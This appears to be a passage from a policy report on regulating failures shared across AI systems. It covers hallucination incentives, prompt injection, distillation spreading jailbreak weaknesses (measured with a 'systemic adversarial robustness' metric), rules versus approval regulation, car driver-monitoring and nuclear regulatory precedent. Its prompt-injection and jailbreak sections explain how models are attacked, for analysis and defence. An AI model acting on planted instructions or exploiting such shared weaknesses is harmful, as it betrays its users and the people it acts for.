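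The incentive to guess is widespread. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four prominent benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, give no credit for declining to answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports the same of eight others, including GPQA and SWE-bench. Developers who compete on these benchmarks all have a reason to produce models that guess.

AI systems that share a tendency to guess can give different wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different wrong title for his dissertation. A regulator who counted only identical wrong answers would miss this shared failure.

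Some errors that people call hallucinations have a different cause. DeepSeek-V3 also answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The word was in the question, so the model was not missing a fact from its training. Rewarding a model for admitting ignorance might stop it from giving a wrong count, but would not teach it to count. By the one-fix criterion, invented birthdays and miscounted letters are probably separate failure modes.

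*Incentives or Ontology* (2025) rejects the whole diagnosis and attributes the failure to the architecture. The paper argues that a language model has to produce a next token and cannot detect when it lacks grounds for one. Rewarding "I don't know" would teach the model where that phrase tends to appear, but not how to recognise when it does not know. Kalai and colleagues, by contrast, say their analysis of pretraining does not depend on the transformer architecture or on next-word prediction.

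The disagreement depends largely on whether a model has usable information about its own reliability. Kalai and colleagues cite research that found signals of accuracy in models' internal activations, which is evidence against the claim that models have no such information. A small test on older models also suggests that models can be trained, or at least prompted, to abstain. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), telling GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to abstain when the evidence was inadequate reduced hallucination to zero on 50 questions, but both models also declined to answer 10% of the answerable ones. The result may not carry over to questions about birthdays, because noticing that a prompt lacks evidence is probably easier for a model than noticing a gap in what it learned in training.

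The pretraining bound is proved, but the claim about scoring is an argument from incentives. A developer could test that claim by post-training two copies of a base model in the same way, except that one loses points for wrong answers. If both kept guessing equally often, the architectural explanation would look much stronger. Changing public benchmarks might also do less than changing training because, according to *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, benchmark reform changes the training signal only where a benchmark is also used as training data.

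### Instructions and data in one stream

The case for an architectural cause is much stronger for prompt injection. Many older security flaws also come from software that treats data as instructions, and engineers fixed them by enforcing a separation between the two, as parameterised queries do for databases. David C gives the hardware example of some ARM processors, which can tag areas of memory by purpose and enforce the tags.

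A language model has no equivalent place to enforce the separation, because the labels that mark an email as data are also tokens in the same input. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its high privileges for someone who has fewer. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models inherently confusable. He therefore recommends using ordinary software outside the model to limit what the system can do, whatever text the model produces.

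This inference rests on how the models work, so it can be drawn without first showing by experiment that several models fail together. It implies that any model that takes instructions and outside text in one stream is exposed, including future models. In the Gray Swan competition, attackers succeeded at least once against all 13 models, which is consistent with this inference. A developer who replaced the transformer with another kind of network but kept the single stream would presumably still have the problem.

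Models with the same basic architectural limitation can fail at very different rates. In the competition, the success rate of attacks was 17 times as high against the weakest model as against the strongest. Training and other defences evidently make a large difference, so a regulator could reasonably ask for better training and still require limits on what the assistant may do.

### Distillation

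In distillation, a *student* model learns from the outputs of a *teacher*. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into models from the Qwen and Llama families, and members of the open-model community have trained models from five developers on outputs attributed to Claude Opus 4.5. A student may acquire its teacher's weaknesses along with its skills. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also cite evidence that distillation can pass on traits that are invisible in the training data, so a developer might not find them by reading the teacher's outputs.

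To measure shared weaknesses, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues define *systemic adversarial robustness* (SAR). It is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together defeat a set share of a pool of models, divided by the number of models in the pool:

SAR = k/M

where k is the number of attacks and M the number of models. If one attack defeats all the models in a pool of six, SAR for the whole pool is 1/6, or about 0.17. If every model needs its own attack, it is 1. Developers usually report how often attacks succeed against each model separately, or how often an attack on one model works on another, and neither figure shows how many attacks would compromise the pool.

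Calculating the exact minimum is impractical for large pools, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate it. They search for an attack that defeats as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest. The estimate can be higher than the true minimum but not lower.

They tested a pool of six models and a pool of eight with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and a separate classifier judged whether each answer was harmful. They tested each pool in its original state, after distillation from DeepSeek-R1, and after further distillation from Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the mean number of attacks needed to defeat every model in the pool, with SAR in brackets.

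| Pool | Original | After DeepSeek-R1 | After DeepSeek-R1 and then Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.258 (0.543) | 3.072 (0.512) | 1.728 (0.288) |
| Eight models | 5.408 (0.676) | 4.072 (0.509) | 3.824 (0.478) |

After both rounds, an attacker needed 47% fewer attacks for the pool of six and 29% fewer for the pool of eight. Most of the drop came from the Claude round in the smaller pool and from the DeepSeek round in the larger one, so neither teacher was consistently worse. Because the Claude round always came second, its effect could also depend on what the models learned in the DeepSeek round.

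In another pool, which had ten small models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared SAR with individual robustness, which is one minus the success rate of attacks on single models. During distillation from DeepSeek-R1, SAR for 85% of the pool fell by 15.0%, while individual robustness fell by only 5.3%. SAR also began to fall earlier. They conclude that SAR is a more sensitive indicator of risk to the whole pool.

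That may be right, but SAR can fall faster than individual robustness even if the models do not become more alike. Suppose each attack has a 30% chance of defeating each of ten models, independently of the others. Defeating nine of the ten with randomly chosen attacks would take about 5.9 attacks on average. If the chance rises to 33.7%, individual robustness falls by 5.3%, from 0.70 to 0.663, while the average number of attacks needed falls by 12%, to about 5.2. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues did not pick attacks at random, and the 12% figure depends heavily on the starting point, so this example does not estimate the effect in their pool. Still, it shows that the difference between 15.0% and 5.3% is weaker evidence of inherited weaknesses than it appears.

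Their experiment with digit classifiers is more convincing on this point. They had one teacher label 240,000 images and trained 20 varied classifiers on the labels. Fooling 85% of the classifiers then took substantially fewer attacks, although each classifier's own vulnerability did not noticeably change. General weakening cannot explain that result, but the result may not hold for language models.

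The language-model experiments have other limits. All the students are open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the main attacks need more access than outsiders have to commercial models like Claude. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report the same trend with several other attacks, but different kinds of attack could give different results. According to the appendix, the original models in the six-model pool had no safety training, so their robustness is a poor baseline. The Claude teacher is listed as Opus 4.5 in the appendix but Opus 4.6 in the main text. The paper is also a preprint.

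The most important limit in the design is that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compare each pool with its own earlier state, but not with similar models that received the same amount of further training from unrelated teachers. The decline could therefore come from the common teacher or from further training in general.

### Shared tools and suppliers

A shared failure may also come from outside the models, such as from a faulty drug database. It should then appear in systems that use the same supplier, even if their models are unrelated, and it should start when the supplier introduces the fault and stop when the supplier fixes it. These failures are often easier to diagnose than failures from training, because a developer can replace a database or search tool in an afternoon and rerun the same questions. The supplier may be a company that users never hear of, such as the testing contractor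 involved in several developers' incidents in 2026.

Test tools deserve particular attention because a fault in one can hide failures in many systems at once. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* cites HaluMem, a benchmark for AI systems' memory that uses GPT-4o both to generate answers and to score them. If GPT-4o tends to accept a certain kind of false memory, every system tested this way can pass with the same fault. An update to the scoring model can also change all the scores while the systems stay the same. A regulator who sees several systems' scores suddenly rise or fall together should find out whether the developers changed anything, and then rescore the old answers with a different model.

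### Telling two causes apart

Suppose six developers each release a new version of their open model. Testers previously needed about four attacks to defeat all six models, but now two are enough. All six developers trained the new versions on outputs from the same teacher model. The new versions may have inherited the teacher's weaknesses, or the extra training may have weakened their tendency to refuse harmful requests, which would have happened with any other training material too.

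The testers can separate these explanations by training two sets of fresh copies of the six previous versions. In one set, every copy learns from the common teacher. In the other, each copy learns from a different teacher, with the same prompts and amount of training. The invented figures below are the numbers of attacks that each explanation predicts.

| Further training | Inherited weaknesses | General loss of refusals |
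|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| One teacher for all six models | 2 | 2 |
| A different teacher for each model | about 4 | 2 |

Only the last row distinguishes between the two explanations, and a result of three would suggest that both contribute. If the teachers had all learned from one older model, their students could inherit the same weaknesses, and the testers would wrongly blame further training. Before the experiment, the testers should check that attacks that work on one teacher seldom work on the others.

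If the number stays near four with different teachers, the regulator should next look at the common teacher's other students, whoever developed them. If it falls to two, switching teachers will not help, and developers will need to retest refusals after any further training, even if they have never used another model's outputs.

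## Deciding what a general rule should cover

A regulator who knows why several AI systems fail alike still has to define which systems a general rule covers, in words that developers can apply to their own products. A definition that is too narrow leaves out some systems with the failure, while one that is too broad makes developers of unaffected systems pay to comply without any benefit to their users. The regulator also has to decide whether to write a rule at all, because examining systems one at a time is sometimes cheaper and safer.

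### Drawing the class

US medical device law defines a type of device in a way that AI regulators could borrow. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classifies devices by type, and eCFR's *§ 860.84 Classification procedures for "preamendments devices"* sets out the procedures for types already on sale before May 1976. FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 21. Food and Drugs § 21.860.3 Definitions* defines a "generic type of device" as a group of devices that do not "differ significantly in purpose, design, materials, energy source, function" or in any other way that affects their safety or effectiveness. Similar controls must also be enough to make all the devices in the group reasonably safe and effective.

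The second condition resembles the one-fix criterion for failure modes, and applying the condition requires some idea of the remedy. For example, two assistants might read email through the same model, but only one can also pay invoices. That assistant has a different function and probably needs stricter controls, so the two may belong to separate types despite their common design.

Laws on AI mostly rely on simpler criteria. A regulator could draw a class by design, by use, by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that went into training the model), by component, or by exposure to the conditions in which the failure occurs. Five invented systems can test these criteria on prompt injection:

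- an office assistant, built on a very large model, that reads incoming email and can send replies
- a CV screener built on a medium-sized model
- a coding agent, built on a small open model, that reads web pages and runs commands
- a chatbot, built on a different very large model, that reads only its user's questions and has no tools
- a loan-scoring program that applies a statistical formula to numbers

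An outsider can plant instructions for the first three but not for the last two.

| Criterion | Exposed systems missed | Unexposed systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| Design: a language model that takes instructions and data in one stream | none | chatbot |
| Use: the EU's list of high-risk uses | office assistant, coding agent | loan program |
| Training compute: more than 10^25 operations | CV screener, coding agent | chatbot |
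| Component: the office assistant's model | CV screener, coding agent | none |
| Exposure: a language model reads outsiders' text and its output has consequences | none | none |

The EU AI Act's category of general-purpose AI models comes closest to a class defined by how systems are built. The definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu covers models that show significant generality, competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many downstream systems. Most large language models fit, but they are exposed to prompt injection because they read their instructions and input as one run of text, not because they are general. A small language model that only sorts customer complaints reads its instructions and the complaints in the same way, yet it may fall outside the category. A rule for prompt injection would do better to cover models that read instructions and input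 together.

Developers can't leave the EU category just by distilling a large model into a small one. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission counts the compute used for both the original model and the distillation. This helps if distilled models inherit the weaknesses of the originals, because it keeps both in the class.

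The AI Act also regulates systems by use. *Annex III*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the high-risk uses. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (Abut, 2026) divides them into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The CV screener falls under employment and the loan program under essential services. The office assistant and the coding agent fall under none of the eight, however much damage an attacker could do with their tools. Classifying systems by use suits harms that depend on the use, such as unfair hiring, but prompt injection depends on whose text reaches the model. The duties for high-risk systems have also not yet taken effect. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the EU has postponed them from August 2026 to 2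 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI systems embedded in products.

Both the EU and California use training compute to define a class of AI models. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). Developers may contest the presumption, and the Commission may also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, had the same threshold (DLA Piper, 2025). A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore exceed the EU threshold but not California's.

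Neither legislature designed its thresholds mainly for prompt injection, and a regulator who reused them for that purpose would miss many exposed systems. SB 53, for example, deals with catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The thresholds would also be a poor guide to how vulnerable a covered model is. In the Gray Swan competition, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, but a compute threshold would probably put both in the same class.

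Legislators still have good practical reasons to use compute. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Under the criteria for that review, developers should if possible be able to tell before training whether the law covers them, the determination should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify it. Compute meets these criteria fairly well, but a compute threshold goes out of date. Recital 111 of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and California's legislators concede that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

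Defining a class by a shared component works best when that component causes the failure. If a drug database contains a wrong dose, the class is very nearly the supplier's list of customers. For prompt injection, a class defined by a single model is too narrow, since attackers succeeded against all 13 models in the competition. A regulator who listed every vulnerable model would end up with the same class as one defined by shared design, but would have to update the list with every release.

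Exposure works perfectly as a criterion in the table because it is also what separates the first three systems from the last two. In practice, it is hard to define and harder to verify. A definition limited to assistants that read outside text and act through tools would leave out the CV screener, which has no tools but whose score can get a candidate an interview. Exposure can also change without a new release. The chatbot joins the class on the day its owner connects it to a mailbox, and the model's developer may never hear of it. EU law has no ready-made category for these systems. The AI Act Service Desk explains that the Act covers AI agents under its definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models, not separately.

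A rule on prompt injection should probably use two criteria, each with its own duties. It could identify model developers by the design of their models and require them to measure and disclose how often attacks succeed against those models. It could also require companies that connect a model to outsiders' text to limit the model's privileges. This division fits the observation in *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) that companies deploying other developers' models often make decisions that affect safety but lack the expertise and inside information to test a model as thoroughly as its developer can.

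The boundaries of a class also determine which evidence a regulator can combine. Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of patients with a drug or a hip implant because the products and the experiences are similar enough to compare. If a class contains both the office assistant and the chatbot, the chatbot's clean record will improve the class average even though the assistant is no safer.

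### When a rule is worth its cost

In the classic economic analysis, *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) calls a legal command a rule if lawmakers settle its content before people act, and a standard if an adjudicator settles it afterwards. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. Rules usually cost more to create, because lawmakers must work out the answer in advance. Standards usually cost more to apply, because drivers must guess what is reasonable and courts must decide case by case. People are also more likely to comply when they can easily find out what the law requires.

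Individual review is not quite a standard in Kaplow's sense, since a reviewer may decide before the developer releases anything. The costs nevertheless divide in the same way. Let R be the cost of making the general rule, c the cost of a full review without it, a the cost of a review that relies on it, and N the number of reviews. Reviews without the rule cost Nc altogether, and the rule with its shorter reviews costs R + Na. The rule is cheaper if

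N > R / (c − a)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the rule costs $6 million to make, a full review costs $100,000 and a review that relies on the rule costs $40,000. The rule saves $60,000 per review, so it breaks even after 100 reviews. If 300 companies each build one assistant, the total cost is $18 million with the rule and $30 million without it.

The saving depends heavily on *a*. For prompt injection, the reviewer must still examine the assistant's tools and measure how often attacks succeed. If that raises *a* to $80,000, the break-even point is 300 reviews, and the rule saves those 300 companies nothing. It might still be worth having for equal treatment, but not to save money.

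A badly drawn class also raises the break-even point. If the rule also covers 50 systems that lack the failure, and each spends $40,000 on compliance, the rule costs $2 million more. With *a* again set at $40,000, the rule then needs 134 reviews to pay for itself instead of 100. Exposed systems that the definition misses do not count towards *N*.

Frequent releases increase the number of reviews a general rule serves, but they can also make the rule obsolete sooner. N counts reviews, so 40 systems that each need four reviews a year generate 160 reviews, and the rule breaks even in about seven and a half months. If developers change their systems so much that the rule is obsolete after six months, it will have served only 80 reviews, too few to break even. Rapid change favours a general rule as long as the rule still applies to new releases, which is more likely for a limit on what an assistant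 may do than for a list of attack phrases to block.

The number of developers matters too. If nine developers each release four models a year, that makes 36 reviews a year, and a rule with the original figures would take almost three years to break even. A rule covering the thousands of products built on those models would break even far sooner. On cost alone, there is a case for reviewing the largest models individually and writing general rules for the systems built on them.

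Kaplow's comparison leaves out what the regulator can learn from companies' conduct. In *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014) assume that each company knows its own compliance costs but the regulator does not. Under a standard, companies act before the regulator sets the requirement, so the regulator can first infer their costs from what they do. Standards are therefore relatively attractive when compliance costs are very uncertain and companies that guess the requirement wrong can adjust cheaply, for example by changing a filter rather than retraining a large model.

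However, a company that is large relative to its market may behave strategically to influence the eventual standard. Kotowski and colleagues consider rules immune to this. That advantage matters for AI because so few companies develop leading models, although they could still lobby while officials draft the rule.

### When the rule is wrong

A simple calculation shows how much it matters that a mistaken rule affects every system at once. Suppose that a decision about one system is wrong with probability p and that a wrong decision causes one unit of harm. The harm from one system then has variance σ² = p(1 − p). If N reviewers err independently, their variances add up:

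Var(total harm) = Nσ²

If one rule decides all N cases, the total harm is N times the harm from a single system. Multiplying a quantity by N multiplies its variance by N²:

Var(total harm) = N²σ²

For 20 systems and an invented error rate of 10%, the two approaches compare as follows.

| | 20 independent reviews | One general rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 2 | 2 |
| Variance | 1.8 | 36 |
| Standard deviation | 1.3 | 6 |
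| Chance that no system goes wrong | 12% | 90% |
| Chance that at least five go wrong | 4% | 10% |
| Chance that all 20 go wrong | 1 in 10^20 | 10% |

If harms add up, a regulator has no reason to prefer separate failures to shared ones with the same expected harm. The higher variance of shared failures matters when 20 failures at once are more than 20 times as bad as one. For example, a hospital whose assistant fails can send patients elsewhere, unless every hospital nearby has to switch off its assistant in the same week.

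The comparison is too kind to individual reviews, because reviewers rarely err independently. They read the same guidance and may share the same misconceptions, such as the belief that developers can fix prompt injection as they fixed SQL injection. If the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance is

Nσ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0.3, the variance for the 20 reviews rises from 1.8 to about 12, a third of the variance for the rule. Separate reviews by people with the same training therefore give less protection than one would expect from the table.

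The comparison also assumes that the authority errs as often as a lone reviewer, which understates the case for the rule. Part of R goes toward a better inquiry. If that reduces the chance of error from 10% to 4%, the expected harm falls from 2 units to 0.8. The chance that all 20 systems go wrong together is still 4%, vastly higher than with independent reviews. A regulator who cares about average harm should then choose the rule, but one who mainly fears simultaneous failure might not.

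How the authority writes a rule affects how many mistakes the systems have in common. If it requires all assistants to use a particular filter, a flaw in that filter affects them all. If it requires that no stranger's email can trigger a payment without the owner's approval, developers can meet the requirement in different ways, and their engineering mistakes will not all be the same. The systems would still share any mistake in the requirement itself, such as overlooking that an attacker could also change an order's delivery address.

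### Does approval suit frontier AI?

The main alternative to general rules is approval regulation. Carpenter and Ezell define it as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. Regulators of new drugs work this way. Several companies and researchers have proposed something similar for frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose systems), and Carpenter and Ezell examine whether the conditions that make approval work for drugs also hold for frontier AI.

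One condition for product approval is an identifiable product. A drug stays the same molecule after a regulator approves it. But a company further down the supply chain can fine-tune an AI model, or add software that gives it new abilities, and either may change the risk. Regulators would then have no clear way to tell which modifications create a new product that needs its own approval. A failed drug on a laboratory shelf endangers hardly anyone, but someone could steal an AI model from its developer's computers, so waiting until release to review it may also be too late.

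The tests are a bigger difficulty. Pharmacologists have long known that drugs can damage the liver, and they can estimate how often it happens using measurements and statistical models. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the ways frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, let alone their probabilities. Developers rely partly on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Carpenter and Ezell liken it to the stress tests that regulators apply to banks. Both kinds of test cover only scenarios that somebody has imagined. For example, US stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

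Approval also requires supervision. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing similar exists for AI developers. Even in the drug industry, companies that promised 85 studies when the FDA approved their drugs in 2008 had completed only 26 of them five years later. An AI company could also develop its models in a country with weaker rules, and the harms from AI may spread across borders more easily than the harms from a drug.

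Carpenter and Ezell do not think these obstacles are permanent. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that data-centre operators could notice it, and high costs may keep the number of developers small enough to supervise. Evaluation methods could become standard, and regulators could learn what to look for through lighter duties, such as registration and incident reporting. US drug regulation developed in a similar way. The law of 1906 let the government remove products from sale but not veto new drugs. The government began reviewing drugs before sale only in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that a drug worked until 1962. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that regulators may not get the chance to learn from a catastrophe.

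Most of these difficulties would also apply to a general rule, which needs a defined class, useful tests and a way to catch violations. They are less serious for prompt injection than for unprecedented catastrophes, because security researchers know what a successful attack looks like and can count successes over very many attempts, as they did in the Gray Swan competition. This is much closer to drug trials, with their large samples and well-defined risks, although attackers adapt to a defence, which diseases seldom do during a trial.

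In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) raise an objection to any regulation that depends on testing AI systems. They argue that a test is informative only if a causal theory connects its result to later behaviour. In a car crash, force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds. They argue that no such theory exists for deep learning. A model learns whatever patterns predict the right output, and nobody can tell from its answers which patterns it learned.

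Stanovsky and colleagues describe a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. A regulator tests it with safe and dangerous requests, and the toy handles every one correctly. By chance, all the dangerous requests contain the word "help" and none of the safe ones do, so the toy may have learned only to refuse requests containing that word. If so, it would answer a child who asked for bomb-making instructions without saying "help". Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently know whether a benchmark of any size indicates future behaviour. They would require human oversight for high-risk uses. For other uses, they would require an explicit statement of how the system can fail and a warning that developers cannot fully prevent such failures.

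The objection doesn't hold for all testing. If testers draw 3,000 sessions at random from ordinary use and find no failures, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one session in 1,000 fails, even without a theory of how the model works. This guarantee lasts only while the system and its use stay the same, and it doesn't cover attackers, who don't choose their inputs at random. The objection therefore still largely holds for deliberate attacks and new situations.

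This objection is weakest against rules that do not depend on predicting the model's behavior. Prompt injection occurs because the model receives instructions and data in a single stream, which suggests placing restrictions outside the model. If ordinary software prevents an assistant from making payments while it reads a stranger's email, an inspector can check the software, and the restriction holds whatever the model has learned. A general rule that sets such limits is better justified than a rule or an approval that relies on a benchmark score.

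### Inattentive drivers

Carmakers and regulators have tried to fix one shared failure with both a remedy for a single maker and a general rule. Many cars can now steer, brake and accelerate by themselves but still need a driver to watch the road. Because these systems usually work, drivers tend to stop watching, and this can happen with any make. In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research body, rated the safeguards on 14 such systems, 11 as poor and only one as acceptable.

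In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can seek a recall when it finds a defect. In December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation of more than two years, Tesla recalled about two million cars because the controls on its Autosteer function might not prevent misuse. Tesla sent the cars a software update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on the driver. In April 2024 NHTSA began investigating whether the update was adequate, because cars that had received it were still crashing.

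UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, is a general rule for systems of this kind from any manufacturer. In the countries that apply it, including those of the EU, an authority must approve each type of system before sale. The system must monitor whether the driver is engaged, escalate its warnings if not, and stop the car if the driver still does not respond.

The recall covered cars with a particular component, one company's Autosteer, so it did nothing about the poor safeguards in other makes. The regulation covers any system that performs a given function, and a company entering the market has to meet it from the start. But type approval applies to new types of vehicle, while the recall reached two million cars already on the road.

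Both cases carried the risk of a shared mistake. Tesla's remedy was individual only in that it covered one manufacturer, and any flaw in the update went to the whole fleet. Under the regulation, a poor test of attention would affect every approved make. It is hard to tell from crash figures which approach works better, because roads, cars and reporting practices also differ between countries.

The two approaches have also had different results as the technology has changed. The United States entered 2026 without a federal standard for monitoring drivers in partially automated cars. In January 2026 Tesla stopped including Autosteer as standard on new cars there, and the recall does not automatically cover whatever drivers use instead. By then, the countries responsible for Regulation No. 171 had amended it to let systems initiate some motorway manoeuvres. Carmakers that add this ability must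 still meet the regulation's requirements on driver attention.

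## From a reported problem to a general rule

A regulator that decides some shared failures deserve general rules needs a procedure for turning a reported problem into a rule. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a written one, the Generic Issues Program. In October 1976, the Commission told its staff to plan such a programme. In December 1977, Congress passed a legal requirement for a plan to address unresolved reactor safety issues, with regular progress reports. According to the NRC's *Appendix G*, a history of the programme's procedures, the staff processed about 836 issues between 1983 and 1999.

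### The procedure

Anyone, including members of the public, may propose an issue, and the NRC's staff will help draft the proposal. The staff also find issues in plant operators' reports of unusual events, inspection reports and accounts of incidents at foreign reactors. Under the procedure in the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Generic Issues Program*, the agency tells the proposer the outcome at each stage.

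The NRC's *What Is a Generic Issue?* (2018) lists seven criteria, all of which an issue must meet:

- It affects public health and safety.
- It applies to two or more facilities.
- The NRC can adequately determine or estimate its risk or safety significance.
- It is well defined, discrete and technical.
- It may involve review, analysis or action by the licensee (the company that holds the plant's licence).
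- No other established regulatory programme or process is dealing with it.
- Regulation, policy or guidance can resolve it.

The programme accepts an issue only if the NRC can estimate its risk. Under reforms that the staff described in 2007, it excludes any issue that would need long-term studies or experiments to establish its significance. A problem can therefore be left out because it is too poorly understood, however serious it might turn out to be.

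An issue that stays in the programme goes through three stages:

1. Screening. The staff check whether the issue obviously meets the seven criteria. A panel of engineers from several disciplines then examines the same question in more depth.
2. Assessment. The staff study the safety problem, its risk and the regulatory options, and decide whether the issue is significant enough to justify regulatory action.
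3. Implementation. The NRC office responsible for the facilities chooses the action and takes it through the agency's normal process for that kind of action. The staff close the issue only when the agency and the licensees have done everything necessary.

An issue can leave the process early if it fails one of the criteria, if the staff refer it directly to the responsible office, or if they defer action until there is more research. Under the procedure used from 1983 to 1999, the NRC handled issues that might need immediate action by bulletin or order, separately from the ranking of ordinary issues.

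The NRC has also published the outcomes of issues that have passed screening since 1983. In this table, a "direct" product is a regulatory document that resulted directly from the issue, and a generic communication is a letter or bulletin sent to many licensees at once.

| Outcome | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory guidance | 18% | 5% |
| Generic communication | 17% | 10% |
| Policy and rules | 11% | 3% |
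| Total | 46% | 18% |

The remaining 36% led to no regulatory product. Only 14% contributed to a policy or rule, directly or indirectly, so even a programme built for shared problems mostly leads to guidance, letters or no product at all. The figures exclude proposals that failed screening, and they count documents, which are an imperfect measure of how much safer the plants became.

### Ranking the issues

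The NRC had far more issues than it could study at once, especially after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. An early points system proved too subjective. From 1983 to 1999 the staff instead compared what it would cost to resolve an issue with the radiation dose that resolving it would prevent:

R = C / (N × T × F × D)

C is the total cost of developing the remedy and installing it at every affected plant. N is the number of reactors, T is their average remaining life in years, F is the reduction in the yearly chance of an accident at one reactor, and D is the dose to the public if the accident happened. The NRC measured D in person-rem, the average dose in rem multiplied by the number of people exposed. R is the cost of avoiding one person-rem.

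Suppose, with invented figures, that an issue affects 50 reactors with 20 years left to run. A remedy costing $15 million in total would reduce the chance of an accident by 5 in a million per reactor per year, and the accident would expose the public to 2 million person-rem. The expected dose avoided is 50 × 20 × 0.000005 × 2,000,000, or 10,000 person-rem, so R, the cost per person-rem avoided, is $1,500. Until September 1995 the staff used $1,000 per person-rem as the dividing line, so this remedy would have looked expensive. The Commission then raised the figure to $2,000, and the same remedy would have looked like good value.

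The ratio only mattered for issues of moderate risk. The staff gave high priority to any issue that was dangerous enough, whatever the remedy cost, and dropped trivial issues even if the remedy was cheap. They also treated the numbers as an aid to judgment, because the estimates of risk and cost were often little better than informed guesses. They set high and low priority a factor of 100 apart in risk, partly to allow for this uncertainty.

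The staff also counted some benefits twice, because they assessed each issue separately and two issues could contribute to the same accident. For issues involving human error, the estimated reductions in the frequency of core melts may have added up to twice human error's total contribution to that frequency. Someone who ranked prompt injection and excessive privileges as separate AI issues would likewise count many of the same stolen emails twice.

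In June 1999 the NRC replaced this ranking with a screening process, the forerunner of the present one.

### Fifteen years to a rule on reactor shutdown

When something goes wrong in a reactor, such as a loss of power to its pumps, control rods must quickly enter the core to stop the chain reaction. Engineers call this a scram. In February 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the government's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, pointed out that a common-cause failure could disable the protection system and prevent the scram. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* describes his warning and the two inquiries that followed, into how likely such a failure was and what its consequences would be. Duplicate equipment is of little use against a common-cause failure, for the same reason that a vote among programs fails when most of them make the same mistake.

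The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors until the end of 1974, published a technical report on the problem in September 1973. After several years of discussions with the companies that designed the reactors, regulators published a status report on each company's analysis in 1975, according to the NRC. The industry criticised these reports as too conservative. The NRC's *Anticipated transients without scram for light water reactors*, whose first volume appeared in April 1978, was partly a response to that criticism. In January 1979 the NRC listed the problem as an "unresolved safety issue", a category for the most important generic issues.

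Because many plants shared a design, the agency then asked the four reactor vendors, rather than each plant, for the information it needed for generic analyses, as the NRC's *ATWS (Generic Letter 79-53)* (1979) explains. These analyses would test whether the modifications the staff had proposed for each class of design would work as intended. In March 1980, the fourth volume of the staff's study, the NRC's *Anticipated Transients Without Scram for Light Water Reactors*, recommended requirements in phases, with the first improvements due within one to two years.

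In September 1980, the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked for changes to the notice of a proposed rule on failures of automatic reactor shutdown. Minogue (1980), in *Proposed Rulemaking to Amend 10 CFR Part 50*, reported to the commissioners that the staff had rewritten the notice to include a history of the problem and a revised justification. The commissioners had still not approved a final rule when the automatic shutdown failed at Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey on 25 February 1983 (What is Nuclear, *The 1983 Salem ATWS Event*). An NRC bulletin that year concerned Westinghouse trip breakers that had not opened on an automatic signal.

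In July 1983 the staff asked the commissioners to approve a final rule (Dircks, 1983, *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram*). According to the NRC's record of the issue, the commissioners took up the rule at a meeting on 1 June 1984, and it appeared in the Federal Register on 26 June. The rule was published fifteen years and four months after Epler's warning, about five and a half years after the NRC had listed the problem as unresolved, and sixteen months after Salem. It is hard to tell how much Salem hurried the Commission, because a draft had existed since 1980, but the staff asked for approval within five months of the accident.

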